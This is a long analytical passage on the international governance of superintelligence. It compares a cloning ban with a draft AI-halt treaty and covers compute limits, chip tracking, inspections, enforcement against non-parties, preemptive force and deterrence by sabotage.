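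Giving up reproductive cloning lost a state almost nothing, even if its neighbours cheated, whereas a state that gave up superintelligence could lose its security if a rival secretly kept developing it. Inspections might reduce the fear of cheating, but they would not persuade a government to stop if it expected to win the race and thought winning was safe.

Doubt about the danger of superintelligence may be easier to overcome than the dispute about the embryo. Failures in weaker AI systems could convince governments that a stronger one would be uncontrollable, while no experiment could establish when human life gains moral protection. If the United States and China both came to believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, each would need less trust in the other to hold back. But the same evidence might also convince them that superintelligence was close and enormously powerful.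 A government that believed this but still doubted the danger would have a stronger reason to race.

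## Institutions that a binding decision would need

If governments settled these disagreements and decided to bind every state, they would still have to define what the rule covered, choose who made decisions under it, check that states complied, revise the rule as the technology changed, and eventually decide whether to lift it. Existing parliaments, courts and clinic inspectors could do nearly all of this for reproductive cloning, but states would have to create most of the institutions needed for superintelligence.

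### What a cloning treaty would need

A cloning treaty needs only one main duty, that each party make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo. Many countries already license fertility clinics, so the officials who check a clinic's freezers and records could look for cloned embryos on the same visit.

Prosecutors would have to cooperate, because a couple might live in one country, hire a doctor from another and travel to a third for the procedure. The treaty could require each state to share evidence and either prosecute a suspect on its territory or send them to a state that will. Treaties against torture and aircraft hijacking already require this.

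States would not need international inspectors to enforce a treaty banning human cloning. If the police suspected that a child was a clone, they could ask a court to order a DNA test. The test would come too late to protect that child. But a secret clinic in one country would give other countries no reason to start cloning people themselves, so a little cheating would not make the treaty collapse.

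A ban on human cloning would seldom need revision if it covered every technique that produces a genetic copy. The parties could meet every ten years or so to review the evidence from animals and decide whether to lift the ban. The draft convention by Annas and colleagues would need only one more article to provide for these meetings.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is far more elaborate. It has fifteen articles and leaves many details to annexes that nobody has written yet.

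| Task | Reproductive cloning | Superintelligence, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo | Training an AI with more than 10^24 operations, and certain research |
| Decide | National parliaments | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Verify | Clinic licences, police and DNA tests | Inspectors and sensors wherever more than 16 powerful AI chips are together, plus intelligence agencies |
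| Revise | Rarely | Within days if necessary |
| Lift | When cloning is safe for mother and child | When people can control superintelligence, and both powers agree |

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with the United States and China, could admit others, and could act only when all its members agreed. The members would fund the system and appoint the head of a technical body, whose decisions they could veto. Day to day, the technical body would track chips, review training runs and keep a list of approved training methods.

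As described earlier, training runs above 10^24 operations would be banned, those from 10^22 would be supervised, and smaller ones would need no permission. For a supervised run, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would then both have to approve the run in writing. A Brazilian company training a medium-sized model in São Paulo would therefore need two foreign signatures. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

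Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the level of the best models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Under the ban, people could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

The draft measures computing power in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every group of chips on its territory with more computing power than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared site, where inspectors could watch it. Very few individuals own that much computing power, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely to run existing models. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

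Someone who stayed under the chip limit could train small models freely but would find it impractical to break the training ban. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could amend the agreement without the other parties' consent, so the Vienna Convention's default rule on amendments would not apply.

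Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want strong controls on misuse, a globally monitored project to build superintelligence, and agreement among experts that the alignment methods would work on it. They leave the details open. The agreement would have no end date, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by refusing to lift it.

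The same veto weakens inspections. The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, but the Council must approve each one by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection of a suspected secret laboratory on its own territory, and the United States could do the same. The other power would learn something from the refusal and would still have its spies and satellites, but it could not look inside the laboratory.

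Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot refuse an inspection that another state requests, yet no state has ever requested one, according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A government may hesitate to accuse a powerful country or one of its allies. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

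### Why the draft also restricts research

Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Suppose a system needs 10^24 operations today. After t years it needs 10^24 / 3^t, which reaches 10^22 when 3^t = 100. That gives

t = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

By then, 16 H100s could train a system in a week that would take them two years today. Reaching that point would take 6.6 years if the computation needed to train the system halved every year, but only two if it fell tenfold every year.

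The technical body could respond by lowering every limit a hundredfold. But the chip limit would then be about a sixth of an H100, and inspectors might need access to people's gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

A sudden advance could also undermine a limit on computation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation than current methods, and a limit designed for those methods would not stop it.

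The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. It would allow some of this research to continue under supervision and ban anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Research on a single application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

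Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Under such restrictions, a student who found a way to train chatbots with a tenth of the computation might be unable to publish it, even if she only wanted to make translation cheaper. Society would also lose any benefits from more capable general systems.

Enforcing these limits would also restrict some freedoms. In his 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants, software that monitors researchers' work devices, and polygraph tests, which he notes are unreliable. He warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression. A government that already persecutes academics could use enforcement as a pretext for questioning them.

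Even these measures would miss some research. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the improvements took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Under the draft, a researcher could legally own 16 H100s without any monitoring. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the later stages of research, when researchers test ideas on large models, because those tests take more chips.

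Most researchers would probably obey the law anyway. Scher guesses that effort on this research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would stretch the 4.2 years in the example to 42. That would make the agreement much more durable, but the estimate is speculative.

AI systems that do research could undo this gain. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. But OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the several-hour research tasks that its staff give them. A government with secret chips and a copy of such a model might need hardly any human researchers, so there would be fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

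An agreement that began now would therefore have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher suggests software that checks users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research, or chips that can run only approved models. Reading requests would be much more intrusive than counting operations, since the same chips also process ordinary people's private questions. Governments could have avoided some of this intrusion by acting before models became good at research.

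### The problem of definition

Jerry Kaplan argues in Persuasion that no clear test separates today's AI systems from superintelligent ones. He concludes that the only effective ban would stop all related research and take the leading systems off the market.

Even supporters of a halt define superintelligence differently. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that there is no standard definition. He describes a system that is better than any human, and probably than all humans combined, at every cognitive task. His institute's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

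No inspector could safely test whether a system meets the draft's definition of superintelligence. But the draft hardly depends on that definition, because it treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only need to count computing operations. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in 1974 by banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, so they did not have to agree on which warheads were too dangerous.

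A numerical limit is easier to apply, but it will ban some harmless systems and could miss a dangerous one that needs little computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, that range amounts to more than six years of progress. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, so states would have to choose between a low limit that blocks useful work and a higher one that may let a dangerous system through.

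More than fifty countries banned reproductive cloning although nobody had cloned a person, contrary to the subtitle of Kaplan's article, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Scher and colleagues cite another precedent, the international prohibition on using laser weapons designed to blind people, though it doesn't stop a state from testing them.

A ban on superintelligence is difficult mainly because it must cover the steps that lead there, which are already being taken and are often useful. Nobody knows which training run would be the last safe one, so the law has to stop developers early and will sometimes block runs that would have been safe.

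### Finding hidden chips

States would worry most about chips their rivals had not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, think new chips would be fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

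Taiwan could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

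The table combines their estimates of a site's visibility with Scher and colleagues' figure of two years for 16 H100s. It assumes that bigger groups of chips work just as efficiently, which slightly overstates their efficiency.

| H100s at the site | Time to perform 10^24 operations | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Legal without monitoring |
| 100 | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |
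| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Satellites usually find it |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Difficult to conceal |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the ban in less than two weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. In one small test, a program analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s use, but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

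Breaking the ban once would probably not be catastrophic, because Scher and colleagues set its limit well below the level they consider dangerous with current methods. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. The danger grows if better methods reduce the computation needed, so the research limits and the search for hidden chips depend on each other.

Kaplan also points out that satellites can't show what a large data centre is used for, which might be processing shopping orders or mining bitcoin. Electricity records don't reveal this either, because bitcoin mines also use a lot of power. American mines alone have an estimated capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Satellites and power records can show inspectors where to look, but inspectors still have to go inside to find out what the computers are doing.

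In the two-state game described earlier, a state that sees a greater risk of ruin needs less trust in its rival before it holds back. So governments that are very afraid of superintelligence could accept inspections that sometimes miss hidden chips. If governments thought the risk was low, even perfect inspection would not be enough without a penalty for cheating.

### Checking the sites that states declare

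At a declared site, inspectors must show that the chips are not secretly training a forbidden model, without seeing the owner's trade secrets or military work. Ideally, the chips would report this automatically. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools a treaty most needs are still in research and development, such as meters inside chips, methods for proving how a developer trained a model, and off-switches.

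Until then, inspectors could use equipment outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a group of chips, so that rivals can check what the chips did without trusting each other's hardware. The method does not cover chips that a state has not declared.

Engineers have begun to build such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that taps the network connections of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats computations to check them. Lucid Computing, another firm, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in this technology, and a test on one rack does not show that it would work across a data centre with 100,000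 chips.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that inspecting data centres could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP, an American think tank, responded with proposals including a verification consortium and a data centre that outsiders could check completely. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, argues that verification could help the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks.

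Inspectors may be harder to find than equipment. An inspectorate would need people who could recognise a disguised training run, and the companies under inspection would want to hire the same people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A halt might ease this problem by ending many of those engineers' current jobs.

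### Other ways to divide the work

In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties let the two countries inspect each other 95% of the time. Under one such treaty, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about half the time. Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches in a worldwide agreement that gives the United States and China special inspection powers. This would reassure both countries, but others might not want American and Chinese officials in their data centres.

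One alternative is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. A board of member states governs the IAEA, and its own staff carry out the inspections. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has supported a similar body for AI. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that closely copied this rule would inspect countries such as Brazil and Belgium but exempt the leading AI powers, which are the most likely to build superintelligence.

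Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer to copy the chemical weapons inspectorate, partly because it works closely with industry. They would add constant monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. They warn that AI changes much faster than chemical weapons, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

An earlier draft treaty would have given more power to ordinary members. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ban above 10^24 operations, with national regulation from 10^21. All parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the computation needed for the same capability would fall by two thirds between annual meetings.

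Miotti's draft only obliges states to negotiate over an inspection agency, so it could come into force before they had agreed on who would inspect. The agency would also study powerful AI and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. A research organisation would then be judging its own work, which is a poor arrangement when a mistake could affect everyone.

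A **joint international laboratory** would go further. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member governments would share control and benefits, so they would have less reason to race one another. But inspectors would still have to check chips outside the laboratory, and a member could steal the laboratory's software and leave. The laboratory makes more sense as a way to end a halt than as a replacement for one. Scher and colleagues also imagine a monitored global project when a halt ends.

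**Certification of national regulators** would leave more to each state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would set standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. Countries would restrict trade with any country that failed. The UN's aviation agency similarly audits national regulators, which license the airlines.

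| Design | Who decides | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The United States and China at first | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Miotti's draft | All parties, then an agency | States at first, then possibly the agency |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | A board of member states | The agency's staff |
| Joint laboratory | Its member governments | The members, or a separate inspectorate |
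| Certification | An international body sets standards and states issue licences | National regulators, which the body audits |

Certification would suit fertility clinics, because an occasional failure by one regulator would do limited harm. It is riskier for superintelligence, because a regulator might be lenient towards its country's most valuable company, and one bad licence could cause a catastrophe. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue.

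The design by Scher and colleagues guards better against that danger but requires far more of governments. Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept it all at once. They propose starting with joint declarations, then secure communication between American and Chinese officials. The incident channel that Stan reported in September 2026 resembles that early step. In their plan, the two countries would next tell each other about data centres and large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

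## Enforcing a global rule on states that refuse

Suppose the United States, China and 150 other countries halt work on superintelligence under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. One rich country that never signed owns AI chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s and announces a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the agreement's limit. The agreement does not bind this country, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, and under the *Lotus* presumption a state may do anything international law does not forbid.

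The training run would take a little over three weeks. Sanctions are the easiest measures to justify, but they can take years to change a government's policy, if they ever do, so they may come too late.

### Measures short of force

**Retorsion** is an unfriendly but lawful act in which a state withholds something it never owed. The state may cut off aid, turn away officials or refuse to sell chips, whether or not the other country has done anything wrong.

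A state takes a **countermeasure** when it breaks one of its own obligations, for example by suspending an aviation treaty, to make another state stop breaking the law. Countermeasures must be proportionate, may not involve force, and are lawful only if the other state broke the law first, which the country in this example seems not to have done. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI. If so, a government that lets a company build superintelligence without safeguards may be breaking the law even though it signed nothing. But that government would surely deny this, and the International Court of Justice could issue a binding judgment only if both sides accepted its jurisdiction.

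| Measure | Example | What makes it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding benefits | No aid, visas or cloud computing | Nothing more, unless a treaty promised the benefit |
| Export controls | No AI chips or chipmaking machines | A security exception, if trade rules would otherwise forbid them |
| Sanctions by individual states | A trade embargo or frozen assets | A security exception, or an earlier breach by the target |
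| Sanctions by the UN Security Council | An embargo that every state must apply | Nine votes out of fifteen and no veto |
| Sabotage | Malware that wrecks a data centre | The same as military force, if it destroys equipment |
| Military force | An air strike | Security Council authorisation or self-defence |

Sabotage is the hardest to classify. Malware that only slows a computer probably isn't force, though many governments would call it a violation of their sovereignty. Malware that burns out thousands of chips does the same damage as a bomb, and most lawyers would judge it by the same rules.

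Export controls are the most useful peaceful measure because they take effect before a training run begins, but they cannot remove chips that a country already has.

### The ban on force and the dispute over imminence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* sets out the two exceptions: the Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself against an armed attack under Article 51. According to Just Security, the International Court of Justice has affirmed that the ban applies to every kind of weapon.

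Building a superintelligence is not an armed attack, so the legality of stopping it by force depends on how early self-defence may begin. On the strictest view, a state may not defend itself until the attack has started. Many lawyers also allow self-defence against an imminent attack, using a test that arose after British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no moment for deliberation. After 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's government claimed a right to strike at threats that were not yet imminent. Most governments rejected this, because almost any country could describe a rival as a future threat.

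Superintelligence fits Webster's test badly. A catastrophe might be hours away on the last day of training, but nobody outside the laboratory would know. The developers may also have no intention of attacking anyone, and it is unclear whether a state can claim self-defence against someone else's accident. Supporters of a looser test can reply that defence may be impossible by the time the danger is obvious. That is a serious reason to change the law, but every government with a grievance could then use the looser test.

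Some governments already stretch the law on the use of force. Israel described its strikes on Iran in June 2025 as self-defence, although inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, had seen no sign that Iran was then making a bomb. The United States attacked Iran in 2026. The Center for International Policy considers that attack plainly illegal because it was neither self-defence nor authorised by the Security Council, but no court or council stopped it.

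States have also begun attacking data centres, though for ordinary wartime reasons. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications Russia and Ukraine give for these attacks. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) finds that Iran's strikes on data centres were probably war crimes, and that American and Israeli strikes on Tehran risked being unlawful too. Anyone who bombed a non-party's data centre would have to justify both using force at all and hitting that building, which could hold a hospital's records as well as an army's data.

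### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council is the main exception to the rule that states are bound only by what they accept. By joining the United Nations, each state agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can declare a threat to the peace and then order sanctions or authorise force. It could order the country in the example to stop its training run, whether or not that country had signed the treaty.

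The Council has used this power to make general rules. In 2004, after investigators learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad, the Council passed Resolution 1540. Every state had to control exports of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to get such weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan had to comply, although none of them had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The vote was unanimous, but critics objected that fifteen governments had legislated for everyone else.

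A similar resolution could oblige every state to stop companies from training AI above a set limit. But Resolution 1540 concerns non-state actors and does not cover governments' own weapons programmes. If the Council copied it closely, the limit would bind companies but not military laboratories. Resolution 1540 also relies on national reports and technical help, with no automatic penalty for a state that does too little.

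The veto is a bigger obstacle. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block a decision, so the Council could act against the country in the example only if none of them did so. The Council could not act against the United States or China, the two states most likely to build superintelligence. The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only recommend action on such matters.

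### The draft agreement's rules for outsiders

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would first limit non-parties' access to AI hardware, making that access a reward for joining. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence. Under Article VI, parties must presume that any sale of AI chips to a non-party is forbidden, while sales between parties are normally allowed. A non-party could still rent monitored chips in a country that has joined, though Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could stop this too.

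If that failed, Article XII would permit "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A single party could act if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was building superintelligence or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government. It would also have to announce what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

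Under Article XV of the agreement, a state that wanted to withdraw would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Other states could still take Protective Actions against it after it left.

Article XII rests on the claim that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions", which is close to the view most governments rejected when Bush put it forward. A treaty cannot settle whether such a strike is lawful against non-parties, because they have not given up their right to complain about it, as parties might. Article 103 of the UN Charter also places Charter obligations above those in any other treaty, so an attack that breaches the Charter would still be unlawful even if the treaty had 152 signatures.

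The safeguards against mistakes are also weak. The agreement's Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Any party could also act on its own evidence, so the risk of a mistaken attack would grow with the number of states able to strike (the unilateralist's curse). If ten states could strike, and each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless site for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one would attack would be about 40%. Requiring both powers to approve a strike in advance would reduce that risk, but either could then block a strike on a friendly government that really was building superintelligence.

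### The argument for acting first

Nick Bostrom made the moral case for pre-emption in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which discussed molecular nanotechnology as well as superintelligence. He preferred international agreement but thought one state might refuse to cooperate. He argued that if its project would probably destroy humanity, other states should be ready to stop it by force as a last resort, because preventing extinction matters more than sovereignty. He would treat going ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression in itself. He wanted them to use no more force than necessary and suggested compensating the country's people, most of whom would bear little blame for their leaders' decision.

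The argument is persuasive if a catastrophe is likely. It is much weaker at the 5% probability that forecasters often give for human extinction from AI, particularly if the target has nuclear weapons and an attack could start a war that kills hundreds of millions. Governments would also have to act on intelligence that might be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons that turned out not to exist.

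### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will make attacks unnecessary, because a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to start it. To limit miscalculation, they want states to make this sequence clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing. They also want strict controls to keep AI chips from terrorists and other rogue actors.

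Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, requires no treaty, so it would work on states that refuse to join one as well as on those that join. But the UN Charter prohibits both the use and the threat of force, so a threat to bomb a data centre is unlawful if the bombing would be. Also, only states capable of sabotage would have any say, and Brazil, for example, could hardly deter the United States.

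According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. States could deliberately make both easier. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can monitor them and, if necessary, break in. Weaker security would also make the AI easier to steal.

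Delaney divides the prediction that MAIM will work into three steps, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects to become nearly powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

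Multiplying these gives about 25%. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is fairly plausible.

The second step is doubtful partly because there is no obvious moment to attack. An AI company can add one hall of chips at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. China might also fear retaliation, and the United States might think China was bluffing. Delaney notes that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would. Small acts of sabotage could also show how seriously China took the matter before anyone fired a missile. But they could also start a cycle of retaliation, especially if the data centre shared a power grid with a naval base.

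Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats orderly. That is a good reason to open communication channels and agree on what counts as a dangerous project, but a weaker reason to encourage the threats.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on withstanding the effects of advanced AI, without trying to slow its development. Resilience would help against a rival's AI-enabled weapons without threatening anyone, but a country cannot count on withstanding a system that nobody can control.

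### The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties and is the best evidence of what happens when states refuse a nearly universal rule. It recognises five nuclear powers, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council, and forbids all other members to acquire nuclear weapons.

| State | Position under the treaty | What other states did | Result |
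|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Never joined | Imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests, then soon eased them | Both have nuclear weapons |
| Israel | Never joined | Applied little pressure | Almost certainly has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Imposed UN sanctions from 2006 | Has nuclear weapons |
| Iraq | Member that cheated | Fought a war, sent inspectors, then bombed it in 1998 | Has no nuclear weapons |
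| Iran | Member, accused of cheating | Used sanctions, a 2015 deal, sabotage and air strikes | Has no known nuclear weapon, but inspections have stalled |

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, and Scher and colleagues note that people generally give the Non-Proliferation Treaty some of the credit. Enforcement has worked less well against determined states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and all built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which withdrew from it. Sanctions made North Korea poorer but did not disarm it, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

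Iraq is the best evidence that coercion can work. Inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme in the 1990s, but only after Iraq had lost a war. The 2003 invasion, motivated partly by fears of a nuclear programme that no longer existed, showed that successful enforcement can go unnoticed.

The Stuxnet cyberweapon destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, until the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. American and Israeli air strikes later damaged Iran's facilities, but the threat of more strikes has kept inspectors out. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Ten days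 later the Russian magazine Profile reported that bills to leave the treaty were before Iran's parliament.

Attacks could hinder an AI inspectorate even more than a nuclear one, because a trained model, unlike a centrifuge, can be copied in hours and moved to another site.

Enforcement also looks selective. In 2008 the United States persuaded nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their usual restrictions, although India had tested weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran, which did join, has been bombed. Iran's concealment of nuclear work is one reason for the difference, but other governments can see that friendship with a great power matters. If the United States and China enforced a halt on everyone except their own allies, smaller countries would have good reason to doubt that the purpose was safety.

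A weapons treaty may still count as a success if four more countries acquire the weapon in half a century. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence would have to do better, because they consider even one superintelligence built by an outsider "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

### Why a cloning ban does not justify force

A coercive measure is proportionate if it is likely to work, nothing milder would work, and it causes less harm than it prevents. An attack on a superintelligence project could in theory pass this test, if the danger was clear and the attack would end it. Attacking a cloning clinic would fail the test because it might kill nurses, patients and pregnant women, including people the ban exists to protect, to prevent injuries to a few mothers and babies. A trade embargo would not be much better, because it could make millions of people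 poorer over the conduct of one clinic.

Criminal law is a milder alternative. The *Lotus* judgment leaves states wide freedom to apply their laws to acts abroad, and they often prosecute their own citizens for such acts. In 2024, Italy extended its surrogacy ban to Italians who hire a surrogate in another country. A state could likewise prosecute its doctors for cloning someone overseas, revoke their medical licences and forbid agencies at home to recruit patients.

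Some people would escape prosecution under such a law. The state where the clinic operates would probably refuse to extradite a doctor for work that was legal there, so prosecutors would have to wait for the doctor to come home. Couples could also hide that they had used the clinic. But a missed case would not endanger the rest of the country, so the state can accept imperfect enforcement.

The heaviest penalties should fall on the clinic's doctors and owners. Imprisoning both parents would leave the child without the people who look after them, though the child took no part in the offence. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to protect children from punishment for what their parents do.

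A government might try to deter other couples from cloning by refusing a cloned child a passport or legal parents. France took a similar approach with twins born to a surrogate in California, refusing to recognise their legal relationship to their parents. In *Mennesson v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that this refusal violated the children's right to respect for their private life, but France did not have to legalise surrogacy. A state could likewise prosecute the doctor for cloning and still register the child.

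Some people would break a ban on human cloning, so states that agreed on one would still need protections for cloned people. Brendan Tobin, in Live Science, recommended these protections in case states failed to agree. States would also have to update their family law. A boy cloned from his father would be his father's genetic twin, so an ordinary DNA test would identify his paternal grandparents as his parents.

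## Would worldwide enforcement need a world government?

Sanctions, sabotage and Security Council orders all depend on powerful states, and no higher authority can make those states keep the rule themselves. If a halt on superintelligence had to hold even after the United States or China stopped supporting it, it would need an enforcer stronger than either country. Some writers conclude that a worldwide rule needs a world government, meaning a single state with authority over everyone, its own means of coercion and the right to collect taxes.

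### The argument for a world state

Competing states have a reason to break a promise of restraint if nobody can punish them. On this argument, only a power above all states could make them keep it.

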